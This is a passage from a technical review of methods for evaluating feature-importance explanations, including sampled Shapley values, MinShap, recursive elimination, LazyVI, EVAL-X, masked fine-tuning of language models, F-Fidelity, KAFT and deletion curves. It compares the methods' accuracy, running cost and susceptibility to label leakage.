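### Estimating Shapley values from a sample of subsets

The exact formula needs v(S) for all 2^d subsets. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, estimate it from a random sample instead. They use the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Suppose we try to predict v(S) by adding up a fixed amount for each feature in S. The Shapley values are the amounts that minimize

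Σ w(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]², with w(S) = 1 / C(d − 2, |S| − 1)

where the inner sum runs over the features in S. The amounts for all the features must add up to v(N) − v(∅).

In the three-feature example, the fitted amounts of 15, 15 and 10 correctly predict an accuracy of 80% for A and B together, but they predict only 75% for A and C, where the true figure is 90%. The additive form cannot represent the fact that B is useless once A is present, so the fit does not identify the best pair.

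The procedure follows from the regression:

1. Draw m subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to w(S).
2. Train a model on each different subset in the sample, and also on the full set and the empty set.
3. Measure v(S) for each model on data that it did not see in training.
4. Solve the regression using only these subsets.

Williamson and Feng prove that m only has to grow in proportion to n, the number of examples in the data. Even with all 2^d models, the estimate would have an error from the limited data, and that error shrinks like 1/√n. The error from sampling subsets shrinks like 1/√m. Once the two are of similar size, further subsets improve the estimate very little. If m = γn, the variance of an estimated Shapley value is approximately

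(D + U/γ) / n

where D reflects the limited data and U the sampling of subsets. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. This holds only if the trained models approach the best possible predictor quickly enough on every subset. For features whose true importance is zero, D vanishes and the usual significance test breaks down, so Williamson and Feng split the data and use a separate test.

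They checked the method on artificial data with 200 features. Three directly influenced the outcome, four were correlated with those three, and the other 193 were noise. With two draws per example, the share of intervals that contained the true value rose to the intended 95% as the number of examples grew from 500 to 4,000. The test nearly always detected the three features that influenced the outcome directly but often missed the four correlated ones, whose true importance was small.

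They then analysed 4,000 records from intensive care units, with 37 features and death in hospital as the outcome. They ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks, and each run took two hours. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, took about 20 hours, while TreeSHAP took a few minutes. They compared the rankings from the two types of model using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.71 for the retrained Shapley values, 0.37 for SHAP and 0.39 for LIME.

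Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP and LIME are poor substitutes for measuring the information in the data. That seems right, but the low agreement is not necessarily a fault, because SHAP and LIME describe a particular model, and a forest and a neural network may rely on different features. The confidence intervals for the retrained values were also wide, so the order of many features remained uncertain.

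The analysis ran in two hours because Williamson and Feng fitted models for only 119 different subsets. They attribute this small number to the sampling weights, which favour very small and very large sets. But for 37 features, the formula for w(S) does not favour them strongly enough to explain it. By a rough calculation, 4,000 draws, one per record, would contain about 3,000 different subsets. The analysis must have used far fewer draws or weighted the extremes more heavily, so anyone planning a similar study should expect to train on more than 119 subsets.

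The rule also suits small datasets better than large ones. One subset per example would require 1.28 million training runs on ImageNet, over 400 times as many as Hooker and colleagues did for their whole study. A smaller γ reduces the number of runs but widens the intervals.

*SHAFF* (2021) chooses subsets by first training one random forest on all the features. It then favours subsets whose features often occur together along the paths of the forest's trees. A few hundred subsets are typically enough. This avoids computation on combinations that the forest never used, but it makes the sample depend on that first forest.

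In Covert and colleagues' catalogue of removal methods, only five train separate models for different feature subsets. Three compute Shapley values, and the other two add or remove a single feature. Statisticians are still extending LOCO and Shapley values. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), for example, derives tests and confidence sets for both when they are used to measure which features explain why a treatment helps some people more than others.

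### Taking the minimum instead of the average

A feature can have a high Shapley value and still be redundant. Zheng and Raskutti show this with a chain of three variables. X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus more noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus more noise again. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome. The gains in each order are as follows, where v(S) is the amount of variance that the features in S explain.

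| Order of arrival | Gain from X₁ | Gain from X₂ | Gain from X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MinShap replaces the average in the Shapley value with the minimum, so it keeps a feature only if the feature adds something in every order. Null monotonicity is the condition that a feature that adds nothing to one set adds nothing to any larger set. Under this condition, the minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero, so with perfect measurements MinShap would select the same features as leave-one-out.

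The two methods differ in how they deal with noise. A leave-one-out score compares only two models, so a useless feature can pass by chance. MinShap draws K random orders of the features, trains a new model each time it adds a feature, and requires the smallest of a feature's K gains to exceed a threshold. A useless feature therefore passes only if noise pushes its gain above the threshold in all K orders.

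Zheng and Raskutti tested this on four kinds of artificial data with 20 features and 3,000 examples, using 50 orders. That takes about 1,000 trainings, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. Across 100 simulated datasets of each kind, they measured the average overlap between the feature sets selected in any two runs, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and from 0.67 to 0.74 for leave-one-out, which tended to select too many features.

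Much of this advantage probably comes from repetition rather than from taking the minimum. Zheng and Raskutti also ran leave-one-out on many random halves of the data and kept only the features it selected at least 80% of the time. This version did about as well as MinShap on three of the four kinds of data, but it took considerably longer.

Requiring a feature to pass every test also makes useful features fail more often. With small samples, or when many features matter, MinShap missed so many that leave-one-out was the better method overall. MinShap may also have missed useful features in a test on house prices in 20,640 Californian districts. With random forests, it selected three of the eight features and leave-one-out selected seven. The models trained on those selections had mean squared errors of 0.346 and 0.320 respectively, a difference of more than three standard errors. With XGBoost,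 the errors were almost equal, at 0.328 and 0.326. In such cases, Zheng and Raskutti suggest requiring a feature to pass most of the tests instead of all of them.

### Removing the weakest feature and ranking again

Recursive feature elimination trains a model on a single series of shrinking subsets. Guyon, Weston and colleagues introduced it in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* (2002) for data with thousands of genes and only a few dozen patients. They trained a linear support vector machine, which classifies a patient by a weighted sum of gene activities, and removed the gene with the smallest squared weight after each round of training.

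The squared weight estimates how much the training objective would change if that gene alone were removed. Guyon and colleagues point out that it becomes a poor guide when several genes are removed together. Two identical genes share the weight between them, so each has half the weight, and a quarter of the squared weight, that it would have alone. If both are in the bottom half of the ranking, an experimenter who discards that half loses their information. If the experimenter instead removes one and retrains, the other takes on its weight and rises in the ranking.

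Each training run scores all the remaining features at once. Choudhary and colleagues' backward elimination is slower but more thorough, because it retrains without each candidate feature before choosing which to drop.

Elimination by retrained accuracy works well in the three-feature example, where it first drops one of the two copies without losing accuracy and then finds the best pair, with 90% accuracy. But it can never bring back a feature it has dropped. In the example with three normally distributed measurements, it correctly keeps B and C as the best pair, but then has to choose one of them as the best single measurement, although A is better than either. Guyon and colleagues also warn that the features eliminated last are not necessarily the most relevant individually.

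On a colon cancer dataset, four genes chosen this way gave an accuracy of 98%, compared with 86% for genes ranked once by a simple correlation score. Rajabinasab and Zimek (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Feature Selection Granularity*, tested the benefit of re-ranking more broadly. They applied five scoring methods, including random forests and permutation importance, to 28 datasets with 20 to 240 features. One version of each method ranked all the features once, and the other repeatedly removed the lowest-ranked feature and recomputed the scores until no features were left. The two versions often produced different top features, especially in the top 5%. Re-ranking almost always led to more accurate classifiers, but its advantage was less consistent when they used the selected features to group examples without labels.

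Rajabinasab and Zimek did not test anything between these extremes, and they leave removing several features per step to future work. Ding and Wilkins (2006) had already tried this with genes in *Improving the Performance of SVM-RFE to Select Genes in Microarray Data*. They removed half the genes in the first round, a third of the remainder in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, which leaves 1/(k + 1) of the genes after k rounds. Getting from 12,625 genes to 200 this way takes about 62 trainings, compared with 12,425 if they are removed one at a time.

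The table gives their results for 246 children with leukaemia. The middle row is for a variant in which the number of genes removed each round is the square root of the number remaining.

| Genes removed per round | Time for the ranking |
|---|---|
| One | about 58 hours |
| Square root of the number remaining | 1 hour |
| Half, then a third, then a quarter | about 26 minutes |

The fastest version selected 187 of the 200 genes that the slowest version selected. Classifiers trained on the selected genes were about equally accurate, at 98% to 100%. These accuracies come from a single split of the data with about 49 test patients, so 98% and 100% differ by one patient. The overlap between the selected genes is more convincing than the similar accuracies.

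Large steps did much more harm in the experiments of Madsen and colleagues, where masking the ten most important words one at a time lowered accuracy far more than masking about 30 at once. The direction of removal probably explains the difference. Madsen and colleagues remove words from the top of the ranking, where several may carry the same decisive information. Ding and Wilkins remove genes from the bottom, where most contribute little, and their steps are small by the time they reach the important genes. *Efficient feature selection and classification for microarray data* also starts with large steps and then reduces them, and notes that researchers disagree about whether large steps do any damage.

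### Adjusting a trained network instead of retraining it

The alternative to retraining on fewer subsets is to use less computation for each one. LazyVI, a method from Gao and colleagues, trains a neural network once on all the features. For each subset, it then estimates how the weights would change if the network were retrained without the removed features.

It first replaces the removed features by their averages and records the error that the original network makes on each example. It also computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would alter the prediction. The method then looks for the combination of small changes that best corrects the errors:

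minimize (1/n) × Σ [yₖ − f(x̃ₖ) − ω · g(x̃ₖ)]² + λ × ‖ω‖²

Here x̃ₖ is example k with the averages filled in, yₖ is its correct answer, f is the original network, g is the gradient, and ω is the list of changes to the weights. This is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, so it can be solved directly, without the many small steps of ordinary training. LazyVI adds ω to the original weights and tests the adjusted network on held-out data. It chooses λ, the strength of the penalty, by cross-validation.

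The table compares average running times.

| Task | Full retraining | LazyVI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores for 4 features | 7.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Shapley values for 100 features | 272.8 s | 50.3 s |
| ROAR curves for 220 ocean temperatures | 3.2 s | 1.8 s |

In the four-feature task, the 95% confidence intervals from both methods contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The Shapley values were close to those from retraining. For the 95 irrelevant features, they varied less between datasets because the penalty limits how much the network fits noise.

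In the ROAR experiment, Gao and colleagues used networks that predict winter rain and snow in the southwestern United States from summer temperatures across the Pacific. They removed between 10% and 99% of the temperatures, either at random or in the order given by plain gradients. LazyVI's errors closely matched those of retrained networks, while the unadjusted original network did far worse. This supports LazyVI as an estimate of v(S). But the order of removal made little difference, even with full retraining, so the experiment can't show whether LazyVI would rank attribution methods the same way ROAR does.

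The approximation treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is accurate only for small changes in the weights. It should be less reliable when the removed features matter so much that a retrained network would work quite differently. When Gao and colleagues started the adjustment from random weights instead of trained ones, the estimates were much less accurate and varied widely. The approximation is also worse for narrower networks. In their simulations, the confidence intervals from narrow networks contained the true value too rarely. Widening the network fixed this but made LazyVI slower.

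All of these networks were small enough to train in seconds. ResNet-50, the network in the 2019 ROAR study, has about 25 million weights, so the gradients for the ImageNet training set would contain about 3 × 10¹³ numbers for each class score. For larger networks, Gao and colleagues suggest continuing ordinary training from the original weights and stopping early. They tried this with an image network on MNIST, removing pixels in random order. A single training step gave almost the same accuracy as full retraining and was five times as fast, but they have no proof that this works in general.

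Random removal does not create this shortcut, because the positions of the missing pixels are unrelated to the digit. But when an attribution method chooses the pixels, a fully retrained network can learn to predict the label from the mask. A network trained for only one step from its old weights may not learn to do this, so its accuracy could differ from the ROAR result. In this case, the one-step measurement might be less distorted.

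## One model that serves many subsets

The methods described so far all need some fitting for each subset. An experimenter can instead train a single model on inputs with randomly chosen features removed. Because this training covers many different combinations of missing features, the experimenter can then test the model on any subset without further training.

This makes a search much faster, although the number of subsets still grows exponentially. Suppose one training takes ten minutes and testing one subset takes a second. Testing every subset of 13 features then takes just over two hours instead of 57 days, and testing every subset of 20 features takes 12 days instead of 20 years. Testing every subset of 30 features would still take 34 years. An exhaustive search over image patches remains impossible, but a search that tries a few thousand subsets becomes practical.

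### What the ideal model computes

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call their version EVAL-X. For each training example, they toss a fair coin for every feature to decide whether to keep it. Removed features get a marker value that never occurs in the data, so the model can tell which ones are missing. Training then maximizes

average of log q(y | x_S)

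over all examples and all random sets S. Here x_S is the part of the input that remains, and q(y | x_S) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y.

The coin tosses don't depend on the input or the label, so all 2^d subsets are equally likely and the objective is an average of 2^d terms, one per subset. Since the model receives information about which features are missing, it could in principle apply a different function to each subset. Each term is largest when q(y | x_S) equals the true probability of the label given the kept features. Training a separate model on each subset would have the same target probabilities, so the ideal model's accuracy on S equals the value v(S) would have with unlimited data and perfect training.

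Random masks also prevent the model from learning to infer the label from the mask. In the earlier example with handwritten digits, 40 sevens and 60 ones share a stroke, and ROAR reveals the label by removing the stroke only from the ones. Random masks remove it from about 20 of the sevens and 30 of the ones. Of the images that still show the stroke, 40% are sevens, the same share as before masking.

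### How close one network comes

A real network uses the same weights for every subset and has limited data, so it can only approximate 2^d separate models. Jethani and colleagues measured the loss from this approximation on three artificial datasets with 11 features each. For each dataset, they trained a separate model on each of the 2,048 subsets, 6,144 models in all, and compared the results with EVAL-X.

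The subsets to be scored came from four methods that choose a set of features for each example. L2X and INVASE train two networks together, a selector that picks the features and a predictor that guesses the label from them. BASE-X is a control that works the same way. REAL-X, the paper's own method, trains its predictor on random masks instead. Each cell gives the AUC from EVAL-X, followed by the AUC from the separately trained models.

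| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 / 0.759 | 0.740 / 0.767 | 0.762 / 0.773 | 0.774 / 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.771 / 0.776 | 0.783 / 0.788 | 0.773 / 0.777 | 0.804 / 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.848 / 0.849 | 0.868 / 0.870 | 0.867 / 0.870 | 0.873 / 0.876 |

EVAL-X always gave a slightly lower figure. On the second and third datasets the gap was at most 0.005. On the first it ranged from 0.011 to 0.027, which was enough to make L2X and INVASE swap ranks. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the trend among the methods is preserved. This holds for the best method, which is REAL-X in every row, but a small difference in EVAL-X scores isn't a good enough reason to rank one method above another.

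EVAL-X was more useful for detecting selectors that encode the label in their choice of features, which retraining cannot detect. On MNIST, L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor still identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. The selector had recognized the digit from the whole image and used the pixel's position to encode it, since ten positions are enough to represent ten digits. A model retrained on these one-pixel images could learn the same code, so L2X would score highly in a keep-and-retrain test. When EVAL-X evaluated L2X's selections, accuracy was 11.4%, close to chance. Accuracy for INVASE fell from 93.1% to 50.3%, and for REAL-X only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

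REAL-X had an advantage because its training mirrors the test. But two radiologists also preferred it when they ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the highlighted regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came next with 2.29.

When there are many features, nearly all masks drawn by coin toss keep about half of them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random mask keeps about 392, with a standard deviation of 14. A mask that keeps only 78 pixels, or a single one, will practically never occur in training. Testing with such a mask gives the model an unfamiliar input, which is the problem the random masks were supposed to solve. The verdict on L2X is surely right, because one pixel cannot identify a digit, but INVASE's 50.3% may be partly due to unfamiliar masks. Later methods either vary the share of features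 removed in training or limit how many are removed in the test.

### Language models trained to expect gaps

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal doubled every training batch by adding a copy of each text that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. On six text classification datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points but made the models much more robust to missing tokens.

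They argue that unfamiliar inputs are a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's reaction to such inputs depends on things that have nothing to do with what it learned. For example, if a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, removing the word leaves only a placeholder that the model never saw in training. Its output for the placeholder, and therefore the importance of every word, depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. They think the usual case against unfamiliar inputs, that the model might have reacted differently if it had been trained on texts with gaps, is too weak because it concerns a different model. If a given model loses confidence when a word disappears, the removal is clearly the cause, because nothing else has changed.

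When each query takes little compute, researchers can also search for important subsets directly. Hase and colleagues looked for the set of words that best preserves the model's confidence when kept, or lowers it most when removed. Given equal compute, one of their search methods was the only method, among a group that included LIME and Integrated Gradients, that consistently did better than trying random sets. It beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points for keeping words and 17 points for removing them. Ordinary attribution rankings can therefore be far from the most important subset, as expected from the counting argument.

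*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) describes a way to fine-tune one model to handle any share of removed tokens. This avoids the retraining needed in Recursive ROAR, which Madsen and Reddy had also worked on. The method starts from RoBERTa, which was pretrained to predict words hidden behind a placeholder. But this kind of pretraining usually hides only 12% or 15% of the tokens, and fine-tuning for a particular task may undo what the model learned about the placeholder. So for half of each batch, Madsen and colleagues draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens. They leave the other half intact to protect ordinary performance.

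Across 16 datasets, performance on intact text showed no loss, although training took up to about twice as many epochs. Training was also sometimes unstable on two of the artificial bAbI datasets, where up to three of five runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge properly.

Two checks tested whether the model could handle missing words. The first masked every token, which leaves only the length of the text, so a sensible model should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that, while those trained with masking passed. The second was a statistical test that compared the network's internal activations on test inputs, masked according to the importance measures, with those on randomly masked validation inputs. The importance measures' masks need not resemble random ones, and only the models trained with masking passed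 consistently. Such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is familiar.

The faithfulness test follows the steps of Recursive ROAR, but uses one model throughout and runs only on the test data. The table compares the two procedures' RACU scores (in %) for RoBERTa, with features ranked by the size of their importance scores.

| Importance measure | SST: masked fine-tuning | SST: Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2: masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2: Recursive ROAR |
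|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Input × gradient | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |

On SST, the two procedures rank the importance measures in the same order. On bAbI-2, Integrated Gradients moves from last place to first, although the three new scores are so close that their confidence intervals overlap. All the scores are higher than with retraining. Madsen and colleagues attribute the increase partly to the absence of leakage and partly to the training, since gradients may work better on models that can cope with missing words. If leakage is responsible, the old scores were too low, whereas if the training is responsible, the measures are more faithful to the new model, but the scores don't show how faithful they are to ordinary RoBERTa.

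Measures that keep the sign of each score can exceed 100%. Leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn, reached 171% on SST. Masking only the words that support the correct label can push the model towards the opposite label, so it does worse than with no words. A beam search, which builds a masking order by trying many candidates and keeping the most damaging, reached 187%. This result shows how much damage a good choice of words can do, which comparing fixed rankings cannot reveal. It is hardly independent evidence of faithfulness, though, because the search optimizes the same quantity that the test measures.

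Chatbots are usually built on causal language models, which learn to predict the next token and have no built-in placeholder for a missing one. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding a placeholder by masking random input tokens during training, while the model still learns to generate text as before. Alternatively, an instruction-following model can be told that parts of the text are redacted. This is much easier, but the model may not react to redacted text as it would to missing information. The test would also need to replace classification accuracy with a score suited to generated text, such as overlap with a reference answer.

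### Removing only a few features at a time

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) prepares the model for a small share of missing features and never removes more than that share during the test. The procedure has four steps.

1. Copy the trained classifier and fine-tune the copy on inputs with up to a share β of the features removed at random. The default is β = 0.1.
2. Rank the features of a test input and take the top s.
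3. Remove a random selection of these s features. The number removed is the smaller of α·s and β·d, where α is 0.5 by default and d is the total number of features.
4. Repeat step 3 with 50 different random selections and record how often the copy predicts the right label. The score is the copy's accuracy on intact inputs minus this average.

For an image with 1,000 pixels and s = 100, each draw removes 50 of the top 100 pixels. With s = 500, half would be 250, which exceeds the cap, so each draw removes only 100. A second score applies the same steps to the features outside the top s, where a small drop is good.

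Zheng and colleagues checked the test on attribution maps whose correct ranking was known in advance. They made these by adding noise to maps from an established attribution method, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points for images. Maps with less noise should score better. They repeated the check at 19 values of s, from 5% to 95% of the features, and averaged the rank correlations between the scores and the correct order. In the table, 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse. The table covers only the removal of top-ranked features. R-Fidelity also removes random selections, but without fine-tuning the model.

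| Data and attribution method | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.57 | −0.76 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.42 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Human movement sensors, Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
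| SST film reviews, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The image models are ResNets, and those for sensors and text are LSTMs, a kind of network that processes sequences. For Grad-CAM, ROAR tended to rank the noisier maps higher on both image datasets. Zheng and colleagues mention leakage and incomplete training as likely reasons. Leakage would fit, since a clean map's mask reveals more about the label than a noisy map's mask. Plain deletion also got the order wrong on CIFAR-100. Because it involves no retraining, it has no leakage of this kind, and its error must have another cause.

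R-Fidelity did about as well as F-Fidelity in most rows, which suggests that removing small random selections often matters more than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly helped for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, and it also helped on boiler sensor data when the test removed low-ranked features. When Zheng and colleagues summarized each curve by its area, F-Fidelity's correlation with the correct order was 0.86, compared with 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.36 for ROAR.

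For text, the simplest test was already almost perfect because random gaps in the input had little effect on the model. The LSTM for film reviews lost less than three points of accuracy without any fine-tuning. With 10% of the input removed, the CIFAR-100 ResNet fell from 73.2% accuracy to 41.8%, while its fine-tuned copy stayed at 73.0%. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how much accuracy a model loses when random parts of the input are removed, and using a plain deletion test if the loss is small.

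Telling a clean map from a noisy copy is easier than comparing two attribution methods that make different kinds of mistakes. A test could pass the noise check and still favour, say, smooth maps over sharp ones. With its default settings, F-Fidelity also cannot measure the loss from removing half the features, because the cap keeps it from removing more than a tenth at once. If two duplicate features are both in the top s, a random draw will often leave one in place.

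The cap also helps to estimate how many features matter. Once it applies, a larger s spreads the same number of removals over more features. If s exceeds the number of features that matter, some removals go to unimportant ones and the score falls. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, the score rises until s reaches the size of the most influential group and eventually falls. In coloured images where a digit filled 10% to 25% of the area, the curves roughly followed this pattern, which made it possible to estimate how many pixels mattered.

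Comparing two attribution methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Most of F-Fidelity's time was spent on fine-tuning, which happens only once, so each further method adds about 550 seconds, compared with about 3,700 for ROAR. The ROAR figure includes only one retraining per method, but a curve with five removal fractions would need five, so the time difference in practice is larger.

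### Fine-tuning for each ranking

Cai and colleagues still adapt the model to each ranking, but they reduce computation by starting from the trained model instead of random weights. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) keeps the top-ranked features and fine-tunes the whole network on 20% of the training data. KAFT-C uses 10% of the data and adapts only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. They reason that if the ranking has preserved the pixels the earlier layers rely on, those layers should still extract useful information that a new head can use.

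With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs, KAFT-C processes a hundredth as many images as full retraining, but the exact reduction depends on how long the original training was. Cai and colleagues tuned the head for ten epochs, while their three small networks had originally trained for 30, 80 and 300, so tuning processed 30, 80 and 300 times fewer images. Leaving the other layers unchanged reduces computation further. Cai and colleagues report no running times.

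The table shows how well the versions that need less compute reproduce keep-and-retrain. Each figure is the accuracy (in %) when only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels is kept.

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full retraining | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| CIFAR-10, KAFT | 42.17 | 46.35 | 62.52 | 69.99 |
| CIFAR-10, KAFT-C | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
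| STL-10, full retraining | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |
| STL-10, KAFT | 33.86 | 36.26 | 37.01 | 42.57 |
| STL-10, KAFT-C | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |

The order is the same in every row and on MNIST. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can replace full retraining for ranking methods, although it covers only three methods and a random control. The accuracies are far lower, so KAFT-C cannot replace v(S).

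The companion test, |RAFT-C|, addresses ROAR's sign problem by removing the features with the largest absolute scores. It again adapts only the head. On CIFAR-10 it did not separate the methods at 90% removal, where random removal and all three attribution methods gave between 19% and 20.3%.

Because head-only tuning takes so little compute, Cai and colleagues could also test ImageNet models. ResNet50 is the convolutional network from the 2019 ROAR study, and SwinT is a transformer that processes images in small windows. Their accuracies on intact images are 76.13% and 81.47%, respectively. The table shows accuracies (in %) after 40% of the pixels are removed. Higher is better for KAFT-C, and lower is better for |RAFT-C|.

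| Ranking | ResNet50, KAFT-C | ResNet50, \|RAFT-C\| | SwinT, KAFT-C | SwinT, \|RAFT-C\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27 | 43.27 | 51.62 | 51.62 |
| Gradients | 36.37 | 32.74 | 49.65 | 54.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 | 22.64 | 43.77 | 29.82 |
| Gradient × input | 46.20 | 29.21 | 55.90 | 53.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.89 | 25.72 | 57.39 | 54.91 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.13 | 25.17 | 67.75 | 50.36 |
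| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.55 | 22.26 | 69.33 | 38.52 |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and the smoothed version adds noise along the path from the baseline to the image. On ResNet50, the smoothed version performs best in both tests. On SwinT, Integrated Gradients does only slightly better than random selection when its top pixels are kept, and removing its top pixels does less damage than removing random ones.

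Removing SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixels greatly reduces both models' accuracy, which suggests that it identifies important pixels, but keeping its top 60% gives lower accuracy than keeping a random 60%, which suggests the opposite. The treatment of signs may explain this, because KAFT-C deletes the pixels with the most negative scores first, while |RAFT-C| treats them as important. The result also depends on how many pixels are removed. With only 10% of the pixels left, SwinT's accuracy is 27.32% with SmoothGrad, compared with 8.01% for random selection and 9.92% for Integrated Gradients.

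Adapting only the head leaves most of the distribution shift in place. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, ResNet-50 reaches 12.98% accuracy under KAFT-C. In a similar test, Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 63.53% after full retraining and 0.5% without retraining. By this rough comparison, KAFT-C is closer to a deletion test than to retraining. Its scores may partly depend on which patterns of missing pixels the frozen layers happen to handle well.

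Both KAFT and KAFT-C also train on masks from the ranking under test, so the mask can leak the label. Leakage raises accuracy, which makes a ranking look better in a keep test but worse in ROAR. L2X's one-pixel code is an extreme case that might well score highly under KAFT. Such codes should be harder to decode with a frozen network, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether it is still the same model

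All these tests measure a model trained differently from an ordinary one, which can affect the results even when accuracy is unchanged. In the earlier review, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", an ordinary model may rely on "great" alone. A model trained with words removed at random often has to classify reviews without that word, so it learns to use "liked" as well. Removing "great" then has little effect, and a ranking that correctly describes the ordinary model scores poorly.

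Zheng and colleagues reply that a small β changes the model very little. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's accuracy on intact images went from 73.23% to 73.10%. On Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM maps looked much the same before and after fine-tuning. Larger values of β made the fine-tuned copy of the CIFAR-100 model more robust, but its predictions matched the original's less often, so they chose 0.1. Other models changed more. A transformer for CIFAR-100 lost over three points on intact images, and a boiler-fault network gained four. The evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because even identical predictions wouldn't prove that two models use the same features.

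Hase et al. and Madsen et al. avoid the objection by using the model trained with gaps for the actual task. Hase et al. criticize EVAL-X because it is a separate model and may not reflect what the task model does. In their approach, the model being explained is also the one being tested, so the test can even assess the explanation of a single prediction. But the approach can't be used to check a model that is already in use. Madsen et al. accept this as a significant limitation, but argue that developers increasingly have a legal duty to think about explanations before deployment.

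Whether EVAL-X's use of a separate evaluator is a problem depends on what is being asked. A separate evaluator is appropriate for finding out which features carry information about the label, because no particular model is being explained. Jethani and colleagues also allow the target to be a trained model's output instead of the true label. An ideal evaluator would then predict that model's average output given only the kept features. This explains the original model without changing its weights. It also assigns importance to features that the model ignores but that are correlated with ones it uses, as does the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations.

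## Removal tests that skip retraining

A deletion test queries the original model, so it tests the same model that the scores describe, whereas a retrained model may use different features. It also takes seconds, while retraining can take an hour. But it brings back the distribution shift that Hooker and colleagues introduced retraining to remove, and most research on these tests tries to prevent that shift from determining the result.

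### Deletion and insertion curves

For an image classifier, the experimenter removes pixels or patches a few at a time and, after each step, records the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for the intact image. Suppose an image has four patches, which an attribution method ranks A, B, C, D. The table gives the model's output as the patches are removed.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
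|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D first, then C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The area under each curve is the average of its values, here 0.40 and 0.66. A good ranking gives a low area when the most important patches are removed first and a high area when they are removed last. Hama and colleagues interpret a deletion area of 0.27 for an albatross photograph as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model no longer recognizes the bird. This is true only if the output stays at 1 until that point and then drops straight to 0.

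The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop from the original output. For the upper row, this is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.5, which equals the original output of 0.9 minus the average output of 0.40. For a single image, AOPC therefore ranks methods exactly as the area under the curve does. Samek and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2016, replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random noise and stopped after 100 blocks, or about a sixth of the image. The size of the drop depends on how confident the model was initially, so later versions normalize it, as Cai and colleagues note.

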